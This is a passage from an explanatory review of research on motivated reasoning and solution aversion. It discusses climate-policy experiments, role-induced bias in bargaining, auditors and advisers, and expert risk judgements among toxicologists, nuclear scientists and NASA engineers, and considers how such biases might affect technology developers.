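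### From the laboratory to people with something to lose

The remedies in these experiments were hypothetical. In the toy model of self-deception, C was about zero because participants would suffer nothing for misjudging the temperature at the end of the century, which left plenty of room for distortion. But B was probably small too, since participants were not about to pay a carbon tax. A real proposal would give people a stronger motive to doubt the problem, while real responsibility would give their mistakes more serious consequences. It is therefore hard to guess whether the effect outside the laboratory would be larger or smaller than 33 points.

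Some participants may not have changed their beliefs at all. Someone who resents a carbon tax can express this by choosing a low number for the temperature, whatever they privately expect. That would be a minor, anonymous form of strategic denial. Rewarding accurate answers could discourage it on a question with a known answer, such as how many violent break-ins the police recorded last year.

Kahan told VICE News that the study was "a very solid piece of research", but that researchers now needed to find out which laboratory effects also occur in the real world. He gave the example of Palm Beach County in Florida, where an initially sceptical board of commissioners agreed to move roads that often flooded. Advocates of the plan had talked about how flooding affected local people and avoided the national argument over climate change. This suggests that presentation can affect decisions, although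 the commissioners could have agreed to move the roads without changing their minds about why they flooded. Rode and Ditto note that few of the studies of policy framing measured behaviour.

Physics Today quotes the journalist Chris Mooney, who warned against assuming that praising clean energy as a free-market solution would calm the public dispute. People outside an experiment have usually heard about several remedies already, and one speech will not make them forget the others.

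Applying these results to technology developers requires a further inference, because Campbell and Kay studied members of the public who had an ideology at stake, not people with an industry to protect. Participants in Study 3 thought about air pollution for a few minutes, whereas the battery maker has thought about her packs for years, and the rule could close her company. She has more to gain from doubting the danger, but she also knows more about it and has more to fear from being wrong. Her expertise could make her harder to fool, or it could help her find better objections to an unwelcome study.

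She may also share the free-market beliefs of the Republicans in Study 3. If so, she might doubt the fire study because she objects to government regulation on principle, and might doubt it just as much if the rule applied only to somebody else's batteries. Her doubt would then be the kind of solution aversion that Campbell and Kay measured, but her financial interest would not have caused it.

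## Later experiments and rival explanations

Before anyone applies solution aversion to a battery maker, it would help to know whether other researchers can find it. The best check is a direct replication, in which a new team repeats an experiment with the same materials and more participants. The experiments below are looser tests, because their designers changed the remedies, the questions or the subject. A failure to find the effect could therefore mean that it doesn't exist, or only that the new version was a poor way to look for it.

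### Emission limits or geoengineering

*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment most similar to Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, with about 1,500 participants each in the United States and England. The researchers had circulated a draft, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, in 2012, so they did not design the experiment as a reply to Campbell and Kay. Geoengineering means using large-scale technology to offset global warming, such as by removing carbon dioxide from the air or spraying clouds to make them reflect more sunlight.

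Each participant first read a news story. In one version, a society of scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide. In another, the same society called for investment in geoengineering as a more effective alternative to stricter limits. A control group read about a town board and its traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article about a study that concluded that carbon dioxide stays in the air longer than scientists had thought and that the planned limits would not prevent disaster. Finally, they rated the quality of the study and answered questions about their beliefs on climate change.

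Kahan and his colleagues sorted people by cultural outlook rather than party. What they call hierarchical individualists value commerce and established authority, and tend to doubt environmental dangers. Egalitarian communitarians associate commerce with selfishness and inequality, and tend to believe in those dangers. The two groups disagreed less about the study after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits. Hierarchical individualists rated the study 0.17 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower.

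The Democrats Campbell and Kay tested had not reacted to the choice of remedy, but the egalitarian communitarians did, much as supporters of gun control had reacted to looser gun laws. This is further evidence that the bias is not limited to conservatives.

The control group also helps show whether a disliked remedy lowers belief or a welcome one raises it, a question that Campbell and Kay's two speeches left open. Geoengineering did not bring the two sides closer together than the traffic-light control did, but in the American sample the emission limits pushed them further apart. This looks more like aversion to emission limits than attraction to geoengineering.

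The remedy had little influence on people's beliefs about the climate itself. The gap in perceived climate risk between people with the two outlooks did not differ significantly between stories. Kahan and colleagues had not expected a single article to shift long-held opinions. Campbell and Kay did report a shift in beliefs, so the two experiments agree only in part. A disliked remedy may lower people's opinion of a new study more easily than it changes their minds about the problem.

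In *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, Skuce (2015) objects that the geoengineering story was misinformation. It described the technology as sparing consumers and businesses the cost of regulation, and expressed no doubt that it would work. Skuce cites a National Academy of Sciences estimate that capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air would cost $400 to $1,000 a tonne. He suspects that hierarchical individualists would have liked geoengineering less if they had known that it would require taxes and some form of world governance.

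This is a good reason not to copy the story in a public campaign. It matters less for a test of solution aversion, which only needs a remedy that some participants dislike less than another. It does suggest another explanation for the result, that people accepted the study more easily because the remedy sounded cheap and certain. But that should have reassured egalitarian communitarians too, and they thought less of the study after reading about the remedy.

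### How far a message usually moves people

The shifts Kahan found are much smaller than the one among Republicans in Campbell and Kay's climate experiment. That shift was about 0.9 standard deviations, assuming the Republicans' temperature estimates followed a bell curve.

Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, pooled 76 experiments, with 76,033 participants in all, that compared people who received a message or similar treatment with a control group. Treatments meant to increase concern about climate change had an average effect of g = 0.08, where g is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. At that size, the average person who received a treatment scored higher than about 53% of the control group.

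Campbell and Kay's effect would be about eleven times the average. The comparison is rough because they compared two remedies with each other, and a welcome and an unwelcome message may differ more in their effects than either differs from no message. But an effect so far above average, from such a small sample, is probably an overestimate. Kahan's 0.17 is a more believable estimate, although it is for ratings of a study, not beliefs about warming.

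The pooled results are also some evidence against the wider idea that conservatives resist climate evidence because they don't want it to be true. The average effect was 0.07 for conservatives and 0.09 for both liberals and moderates, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rode and colleagues point out that liberals already believed in climate change and had less room to increase their belief, which could hide some conservative resistance. Only four of their samples used a message about the economy, which is too few for any conclusion about free-market remedies, especially as the category also included warnings about the economic damage from climate change.

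Messages increased people's belief that climate change is happening (g = 0.12) more than they increased support for policies to address it (g = 0.01). Some people can evidently become more convinced of a problem without becoming more supportive of its remedies.

A few researchers have reported that messages backfire. Zhou (2016) randomly assigned 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents to read one of eight persuasive passages or a single neutral sentence. Those who read a persuasive passage became more resistant to action on climate change, whatever the passage argued and whoever it came from. However, each of the nine groups had only about 53 people. Rode and colleagues' average effect for conservatives is small but positive, so backfiring is probably not the usual reaction.

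Campbell and Kay's green-technology speech may have worked because it was cheerful, and Feinberg and Willer's work on frightening messages is relevant to this possibility. They argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* that such messages threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that people protect this belief by denying global warming. Among people who strongly believed in a just world, dire messages reduced scepticism when they offered a solution and increased it when they did not.

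Ten years later, Feinberg and Willer joined Abeles and colleagues in proposing new versions of these experiments, with 6,860 participants in total (*The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021). They thought the original samples were too small, and public opinion had since changed. The concern about sample size applies equally to Campbell and Kay's experiments. Feinberg and Willer's theory also predicts that any credible solution will reduce denial, while solution aversion predicts that some solutions will increase it.

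### Preparing for the weather instead of preventing it

If Republicans doubt climate change because they dislike emission limits, they might be more open to the subject when the proposed response is to prepare for its effects. Measures such as sandbags and home insurance don't restrict industry, and they fit conservative ideas about self-reliance. In *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025) compared the two approaches in a preregistered survey of 1,516 Republicans, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collected the data.

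On a seven-point scale, the Republicans averaged 4.47 on beliefs about the need to adapt to climate change and 4.32 on beliefs about the need to reduce it. Their support for government policies showed a similar gap, at 4.41 for adaptation and 4.18 for reduction. However, they said they were personally more willing to reduce emissions than to prepare for extreme weather, perhaps because some ways of reducing emissions, such as using efficient light bulbs, save money, while preparations such as buying sandbags cost money.

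The gap in beliefs fits solution aversion, but it is a weak test of the idea because people were answering different questions. The adaptation questions were about whether the harm from extreme weather was getting worse, while the other questions were about whether climate change was happening and whether humans were causing it. Someone can notice worse storms without having an opinion about their cause.

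Bayes and colleagues showed half of the participants, chosen at random, a version of the adaptation questions with an added phrase attributing the extreme weather to human-induced climate change. This lowered their average on adaptation beliefs from 4.60 to 4.34 and their support for adaptation policies from 4.59 to 4.23. Motivated reasoning isn't needed to explain part of the drop in beliefs, since it is harder to agree that storms are getting worse because of human activity than to agree that they are getting worse. This doesn't explain the drop in policy support, because the policies, such as tax credits for pumps and sandbags, were the same in both versions. That effect, the reverse of solution aversion, appeared mainly among people who identified strongly as Republicans.

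### Disbelief without a motive

In many studies of motivated reasoning, two groups read the same evidence and judge it differently. Critics object that this can happen without any wish to reach a particular conclusion. Rode and colleagues cite work, including a 2019 review by Druckman and McGrath, that found little evidence of directional motives in responses to climate information. People may be trying to be accurate but start from different beliefs and trust different sources.

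*The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations. In the experiment, telling people about the scientific consensus changed their beliefs in the short run, but did not increase their support for climate policy or their willingness to donate real money. The researchers list strong prior beliefs, partisan bias, cultural norms and several other possible causes, all of which fit this result.

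Prior beliefs can affect how people judge the quality of a study, as well as where they end up. Suppose two people hear that the fire-safety institute has declared a battery pack dangerous. Both think there is an 80% chance that the institute is reliable. In this simplified example, a reliable institute always gets the answer right, and an unreliable one announces danger half the time whatever the truth. If p is the reader's prior belief that the pack is dangerous, Bayes' rule gives:

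trust after the report = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2 × 0.5)

| | Thinks danger likely | Thinks danger unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the danger before | 80% | 10% |
| Trust in the institute before | 80% | 80% |
| Trust in the institute after | 86% | 44% |
| Belief in the danger after | 97% | 50% |

The second reader now rightly has a much lower opinion of the institute. A surprising announcement is more likely to come from an unreliable source, just as a bathroom scale that shows a loss of ten kilos overnight is probably broken. If a researcher asked both readers to grade the study, their grades would show exactly the pattern that motivated scepticism predicts, even though neither reader cares what the answer is.

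The second reader would still make a mistake if he used his new 44% trust in the institute to weigh the same report again from the beginning. He would then put the danger at 22% instead of 50%. This is the double counting that Kahan calls confirmation bias. To detect it, a researcher would need to measure both the reader's belief and his trust in the institute before he heard the report, and few experimenters do.

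### What random assignment rules out

Campbell and Kay largely avoid this objection because they assigned remedies at random. Prior beliefs can't explain why Republicans given one remedy differed from Republicans given the other, though they may explain why Republicans and Democrats differ. The same is true of Kahan's comparison between geoengineering and emission limits.

The remedy could still change how much readers trust the source. This is less of a problem in Kahan's experiment, because the news stories described the scientists who recommended the remedy as unaffiliated with the researchers who did the study. Readers have little reason to think worse of a study because other people used it to argue for emission limits, though they might do so anyway if they have learned to distrust whatever such people quote.

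Researchers can also measure trust directly. In *Controversy matters*, participants read an article in which an invented scientist described the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The scientist either proposed nothing, proposed a law to warn the public or proposed a law to regulate the problem. Participants then answered questions about his credibility. If researchers added a question about the danger itself, they could check whether proposing regulation lowers belief in the danger even among people who trust the scientist as much as before. They would have to interpret the result carefully, because the proposal might affect who still trusts him.

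Party loyalty remains a rival explanation because researchers cannot randomly assign party membership. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) quote Robert Inglis, a Republican congressman who had called climate change "hooey" in the 1990s without looking into the science. He recalled opposing the cause simply because the Democrat Al Gore supported it. Inglis could therefore reject the problem without having an opinion about carbon taxes.

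Campbell and Kay's regulation speech may have worked as the same kind of signal. Experimenters could separate this effect from dislike of the remedy by telling participants that leading Republicans had proposed both remedies. If the regulation speech still lowered belief in warming, party loyalty would be a much less likely cause.

Surveys without random assignment also leave the direction of causation unclear. In *Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption of alcohol, tobacco, and food*, for example, people who thought a policy would work were far more likely to accept it. Yet when the researchers gave people evidence that a policy worked, acceptance rose by only three to five percentage points, and most participants still said the policy would not be effective. The researchers suggest that some people may decide whether they like a policy before judging its effects,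 although they had no direct evidence for this.

Campbell and Kay's correlational study had the same weakness, and so would a survey of engineers. Someone who thinks the risk from a technology is small will naturally see a costly safety rule as a waste of money. A survey would therefore find a correlation between doubting the risk and opposing the rule even if every engineer were perfectly rational.

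### Misreading evidence about AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, applied a related method to AI. In two preregistered experiments with 1,692 and 2,464 German adults, they tested whether people misread simple statistics that conflict with their views.

Participants saw a small table from an invented evaluation and had to say which of two options performed better. One table showed how satisfied people were with the handling of their applications for parking permits:

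| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| AI | 202 | 41 |

In the first experiment's table, the clerks had more satisfied customers than the AI, but only because they handled more applications. The correct method is to compare proportions, which shows that the AI did better, since about 78% of the clerks' customers were satisfied, compared with 83% of the AI's. Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so that the clerks did better. The second experiment used similar tables about the safety of self-driving cars and about predictions of whether prisoners would commit another serious crime after early release.

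Some participants saw neutral labels, such as "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", in place of the clerks and the AI. This controlled for numerical skill. If AI enthusiasts were simply better with numbers, they would have done better on the neutral tables too.

Hemesath and Tepe first measured two possible sources of bias. A long questionnaire covered general attitudes to AI, including whether people found it exciting or sinister. A shorter set of questions covered regulation, but the answers hardly correlated with one another, so the researchers used only the question of whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. They expected people who wanted stricter rules to welcome a result in which humans did better than the AI, and everyone else to welcome the opposite result.

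| Use of AI | Effect of attitudes to AI | Effect of views on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | About 20 points more correct answers when the result was welcome, over 20 fewer when it was unwelcome | No clear effect |
| Self-driving cars | Similarly strong | Slight and uncertain |
| Predicting reoffending | Fewer correct answers when the result was unwelcome, no gain when it was welcome | Up to 15 points fewer correct answers when the result was unwelcome |

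The figures in the table compare people at the extremes of each scale with those who saw neutral labels. Attitudes to AI affected answers in all three cases, but views on regulation clearly did so only for the prediction of reoffending. Even there the evidence is mixed, because the single question was a crude measure. The researchers found stronger effects with a different question, which asked whether individuals should judge the benefits and drawbacks of AI for themselves.

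Hemesath and Tepe's tables have correct answers, which is an advantage over most research in this field. But they did not randomly assign people's attitudes, so prior beliefs remain a possible explanation. On the parking tables that named clerks and AI, participants chose correctly only 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many of them probably could not work out the answer. Someone who could not, but who thought AI usually does well, could reasonably guess that it did well here. Such guesses would produce the same pattern as motivated reasoning, and the pattern would disappear when the labels were neutral, as it did.

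Guessing explains the results less fully in the second experiment, where 66% answered correctly about cars and 61% about reoffending, and attitudes still mattered. Hemesath and Tepe acknowledge that people may instead have treated the table as one piece of evidence among others and given it less weight when it contradicted what they already thought. They suggest varying the source of the figures, for example between an independent scientific body and a partisan think tank. Paying people for correct answers would also be useful, because it would give them a reason to do the arithmetic.

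These experiments don't test solution aversion directly, because nobody in them proposed a rule, but they raise the possibility that liking a technology biases people more than disliking its regulation does. An engineer at an AI company may well have both feelings, so the two biases are easy to confuse. If the battery maker doubts the fire study because she likes her design, withdrawing the certification rule will not change her mind.

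## Experiments that give people money or a role to protect

The battery maker may have chosen her business because she already thought batteries were safe. Experimenters can avoid this selection effect by randomly assigning people a reason to hope that a claim is true or false.

### Two sides of a motorcycle accident

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. As Autor explains in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), pairs of people played the plaintiff and the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had the same pages. Each guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had half an hour to bargain over $10 of real money, which stood for the $100,000, and both sides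 paid legal fees for delay. If they never agreed, the defendant paid the judge's actual award of $30,560, scaled down to $3.06.

Some pairs learned their roles as plaintiff and defendant before they read the testimony. Others read it and predicted the award first, then learned their roles just before bargaining. The researchers already knew that people with more biased predictions were less likely to settle. Bias might prevent deals, but stubborn people might also both make extreme predictions and turn down reasonable offers. Randomly assigning the order removes the second explanation, because both groups should contain about as many stubborn people. Both groups also bargained for the same money, so they differed only in whether they knew, while reading, what they wanted the testimony to show.

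Pairs who knew their roles from the start were less likely to settle. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the researchers allowed for how differently the two sides saw the case, which suggests that the bias arose while people read it. The researchers had expected this because they thought it was easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change a fair estimate after making one. The battery maker is in the same position as the pairs who knew their roles from the start, because she owned the company long before the fire study arrived.

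Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People again settled less often when they knew their roles first, and a self-serving weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop. But the effect was so much smaller than in the original that a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call their replication successful. Knowing the role first probably does matter, but less than the 1995 result suggested.

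In a later experiment, reported in *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students argue the same case for points towards a course grade, with a reward for guessing the award accurately. Plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than defendants', and 35% of pairs failed to settle. The researchers asked students in other pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. In those pairs the gap was only $4,676, which could be due to chance, and 4% failed to settle.

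If the students had been exaggerating on purpose, writing a list would have given them no reason to stop. But the instructions also warned plaintiffs that judges often award less than they expect, and defendants that judges often award more, so some students may have just adjusted their guesses. One reason to doubt this is that the same researchers had earlier found that telling people about the bias made no difference. People expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

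### What hired agents privately believe

People about to bargain have a reason to convince themselves that their position is strong, and $1 for accuracy is a weak incentive not to. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) therefore studied people who give opinions on behalf of someone else.

Their first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the largest American accounting firms. The auditors judged five companies' accounts in cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Some read that the company had hired them, and the rest read that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Their own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. The researchers could not have paid auditors for correct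 answers, because the cases had no agreed right answer.

A gap of eight percentage points is modest, but a line of text about an imaginary employer was enough to produce it. The auditors were also on their guard against bias, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

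The other two experiments tested whether such judgements are sincere. Each put 112 non-professionals in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and one agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company that was for sale. The agents first advised their clients, then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned $3 extra if it came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by eight professors of accounting and finance, so they had nothing to gain financially from biasing it.

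| Agents | Average private valuation | How far they thought their role had shifted it |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents, second experiment | $17.6 million | Up by $0.89 million |
| Buyers' agents, second experiment | $9.8 million | Down by $0.13 million |
| Sellers' agents, third experiment | $16.5 million | Up by $1.14 million |
| Buyers' agents, third experiment | $11.3 million | Down by $0.61 million |

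The agents knew their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. They could also bet on their accuracy, winning $6 instead of $3 if they came within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. In the third experiment, 57% took the bet, although only 25% of the valuations were that close. People who knew they were skewing their figures would presumably have corrected them or declined to bet.

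A more innocent explanation for part of the gap is that the agents may have treated their client's own valuation, which they had just seen, as information about the company. But in the second experiment, the gap remained significant after the researchers controlled for that valuation.

In the second experiment, some agents received a fixed $9, some a payment that depended on their client's deal, and some the chance of future business from the client. The type of pay had no significant effect on the private valuations, and Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to a client matters more than money. The evidence for that is weak, because there were only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of role and pay. With so few, a type of pay would have had to change the gap by roughly $8 million to be statistically significant, which is as large as the whole gap. The experiment better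 supports the conclusion that bias doesn't require a financial stake in the deal, since agents on a fixed fee were biased too. An engineer who owns no shares in her company could therefore still come to see its products from the company's side.

### A bias that outlasts the role

In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) ended the role before they asked for a judgement. In Bonn, 149 students played interns for either the prosecution or the defence of an employee accused of stealing from the company safe. They spent 20 minutes sketching a pleading, then predicted how a real German court had decided the case, earning €5 if they were right. Among the students who had worked for the prosecution, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of those who had worked for the defence.

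The two researchers then offered another 92 students €100 for a correct prediction, which they paid out one time in ten. These students took nearly twice as long to decide, but the gap was still 16 points. Neither result is strong on its own (p = 0.04 in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, on one-sided tests), but the two agree closely. In both experiments the bias appeared only among the students who decided quickly. Slow thinking may have corrected it, or people who were already less biased may have found the case harder and so taken longer.

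Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found a larger gap among 391 American law students, who were not paid for accuracy. They argued an insider-trading case before a classmate who played a Supreme Court justice, then predicted the outcome in an anonymous survey. About half of the students who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued against it. Most had learned their role no more than 40 minutes earlier, but the gap was about the same in one class that had known for five days. A reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect, although the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect.

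These students had no remaining reason to favour a side, so Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". Engel and Glöckner think the cause is a need for coherence, which leads someone preparing a case to build a story from the evidence and then give less weight to whatever does not fit. Their students rated the same kinds of evidence before learning about the case and again at the end. By then they had mostly marked down the evidence against their own side and hardly changed their ratings of the evidence for it. These changes statistically accounted for the whole effect of the role.

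A motive may still have started the process, since the role made one story more attractive than the other. But if the bias can outlast its motive, checking whether doubt fades once the remedy is gone is less informative. If the battery maker has spent six months arguing against the fire study, she may keep doubting it after the certification rule is withdrawn, at least for a while. Her continued doubt would be weak evidence that the rule had nothing to do with it.

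### Advisers and their commission

In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) varied when advisers learned about their financial incentive. Some learned about it before they evaluated the available investments, and others only after they had privately evaluated them. Those who learned about it first gave more biased advice. The experiments had more than 2,000 participants, according to the trade publication RIA Intel.

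Varying when advisers learn of a commission separates self-deception from lying without paying them for accurate beliefs. An adviser willing to lie for a commission can do so whenever she learns of it, but one who wants to think of herself as honest has to persuade herself that the product is good, which is easier if she hasn't yet judged it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of advisers recommend a product when it pays no commission, 45% when they learn of the commission after judging the product, and 60% when they learn of it before. The rise from 30% to 45% would mostly reflect knowingly biased advice, and the further rise to 60% would reflect self-deception.

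Learning about the incentive early also changed what advisers believed about the investments. Advisers still gave biased advice when they had only minimal justifications for it, but stopped when the researchers removed every justification. This fits the theoretical prediction that people have less room to distort clear evidence. It also suggests that employees will find it harder to fool themselves about a clear test result than about what the result means for the world.

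Saccardo told Carnegie Mellon University that delaying information about commissions and leaving less room for ambiguity could reduce self-deception among financial advisers. A technology company could reduce ambiguity, but it could hardly delay telling staff about their incentives, because they know who employs them before they see any safety test.

### Convenient beliefs about other people

People can also excuse a selfish act by thinking badly of whoever it hurts. Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently Upset*, tested this with a game in which an allocator divided tokens with a recipient. The recipient could accept a side payment in return for shrinking the total. Allocators who could take more of the recipient's tokens took more. They were also more likely to believe that recipients had accepted side payments, even when they were offered a prize for accuracy.

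Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2020), in *On self-serving strategic beliefs*, looked for the same effect and did not find it. In their first study, a player could take money from an opponent to stop the opponent from causing harm later, so a player who wanted the money had a reason to decide that the opponent was malicious. They rewarded accurate beliefs and found that players believed the same things about their opponents as neutral third parties, who had nothing to gain from either answer.

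The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams made different comparisons. Di Tella and colleagues compared allocators who had more to gain with allocators who had less. Ging-Jehli and colleagues analysed three datasets together, including Di Tella's, and found no evidence that anyone was too negative about other people's intentions. But people with a greater incentive to think badly of others did have less positive beliefs than people without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that neutral observers think 50% of recipients took the side payment, allocators with little to gain think 40% did, and allocators with a lot to gain think 50% did. The incentive has then shifted beliefs by ten points, from too positive to accurate.

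A gap between the beliefs of two groups with opposite interests shows that at least one group is wrong, but not which one or by how much. The same problem would arise in comparing AI developers with their critics. Adding a neutral group helps. In Spamann's experiment, 40% of the students who had played justices expected the government to win, roughly halfway between the figures for the two sides, so both sets of advocates had probably shifted their expectations.

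### How a technology company differs

The research most similar to a dispute over regulation concerns doctors. George Loewenstein, who worked on the motorcycle experiments, heard objections to a hospital's new conflict-of-interest policy and wondered whether they would seem as ridiculous if they were about another field. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that his team found motivated bias in physicians' assessments of policies meant to regulate physicians, and a stronger bias of this kind among financial planners. These findings concern opinions of a remedy, and a doctor who objects to a ban on gifts from drug companies might still accept that gifts influence prescriptions.

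Some evidence also comes from people with real stakes. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found a similar self-serving bias. But the negotiators were not randomly assigned to their sides, and Autor points out that their answers may have been strategic.

The most useful result for technology companies is that a role can bias sincere judgement within an hour, even when the role is pretend and the person earns money for being right. It would be surprising if engineers were immune, since the auditors were not, despite having five years of experience on average. The size of the bias is harder to predict. Engineers spend years in their roles rather than minutes, although Spamann's students were no more biased after five days than after half an hour. Engineers also have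 a salary and a reputation at stake rather than $3, which could make them more biased or more careful.

Participants in the laboratory estimated answers that the experimenters already knew, such as a judge's award or a panel's valuation. The experiments so probably understate how far an engineer's judgment could be distorted on questions that may stay open for years, such as whether a future model could escape human control.

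None of these researchers varied the remedy for a danger while keeping everything else the same. In the motorcycle case, a finding that the plaintiff was badly hurt also means a larger bill for the defendant, so a defendant's bias could come from wanting to pay less or from wanting his side to win. A small change to the experiment could separate these motives. Before reading the testimony, half of the defendants would learn that they must pay any award themselves, and the other half that a public fund will pay it. Everyone would then estimate how serious the motorcyclist's injuries were. Both groups would be on the same side of the same case, so if those who had to pay gave lower estimates, the remedy would explain the difference.

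## Engineers, scientists and firms in other industries

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns people to employers at random, so differences between employees of different firms are harder to interpret. But studies of real industries can examine experts with careers at stake. Some of these experts have also left evidence of their private beliefs in their house purchases or in company files that later became public.

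### Toxicologists and their employers

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed American toxicologists about the dangers of chemicals. Among other things, they asked whether a study finding that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the question in later surveys in Canada (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and Britain (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996).

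| Share who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Industry toxicologists were the most doubtful in all three countries, but the gap was much smaller in the later surveys. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so the 16-point gap between industry and universities could be due to chance. The British gap of about 10 points could also be due to chance.

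The researchers also asked whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, without mentioning cancer. In Britain, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 37% of academics. When the question specified that the animals had developed cancer, agreement fell to 30% in industry and rose slightly among academics. The American toxicologists had shown a similar reversal. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic wrote in *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version of the 1992 article, that those in industry were somewhat more confident than others in animal tests generally, but less confident in tests that found cancer.

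This pattern is consistent with motivated scepticism, since people trusted a method less when its result was unwelcome. But toxicologists also have a technical reason to distrust positive cancer tests. Laboratories give animals very high doses, which can cause tumours by damaging tissue in ways that small doses do not. Of the British toxicologists, 86% thought that such effects led animal studies to overestimate the risk to humans. Toxicologists in industry had done more product testing than academics, so they may have seen more false alarms.

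Women were more likely than men to think that animal cancers predict human ones, and they made up 38% of the British academics but only 23% of the industry group. The different mix of men and women explains little of the ten-point gap, though. Even if women had been 20 points more likely than men to agree, it would account for only three points.

Selection effects are harder to dismiss, because people who worry less about risks in general may be more willing to work in the chemical industry. British academics were also more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in alcohol and suntanning, by more than 15 percentage points in each case, and chemical companies have no obvious interest in playing down the risk of suntanning.

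### Scientists and nuclear waste

Scientists' views on nuclear waste also varied with the type of employer. Barke and Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers for *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993). In *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues describe the respondents as members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico. Scientists who worked for universities or for state and local governments saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the difference by employer did not depend on field.

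State and federal scientists differed in their views even though both worked for governments. The federal government produced nuclear waste and needed somewhere to put it, while the states could end up with it. The scientists' views therefore matched their employers' stakes more closely than they matched the division between public and private work.

Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, later surveyed groups with stronger loyalties: 872 scientists at national laboratories and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear programmes. They asked both groups how small doses of radiation affect cancer risk. Under the threshold model, doses below some level do almost no harm, while under the linear model even a tiny dose adds a proportionate risk. Among the laboratory scientists, 70% thought the threshold model was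 the most likely, compared with 48% of the Union's members.

The researchers mention selection, the influence of colleagues and organisations' interests as possible causes of the 22-point gap. They also asked which model the government should assume when it sets safety standards. About half of each group chose a more cautious model than the one they believed, and less than 1% chose a less cautious one. Many laboratory scientists thought low doses were probably harmless but still favoured rules that assumed otherwise, even though such rules could make cleaning up their own industry vastly more expensive. A dislike of strict rules is therefore unlikely to explain those scientists' low estimates of the risk.

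### The chance of losing a space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. NASA's director of shuttle operations recalled a less extreme official estimate of 1 in 10,000 in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

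Feynman also collected estimates of how often the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers were over thirty times as optimistic as NASA's, so the disagreement was not only between people who understood engines and people who did not. But these figures came partly from informal interviews and may represent only a few people.

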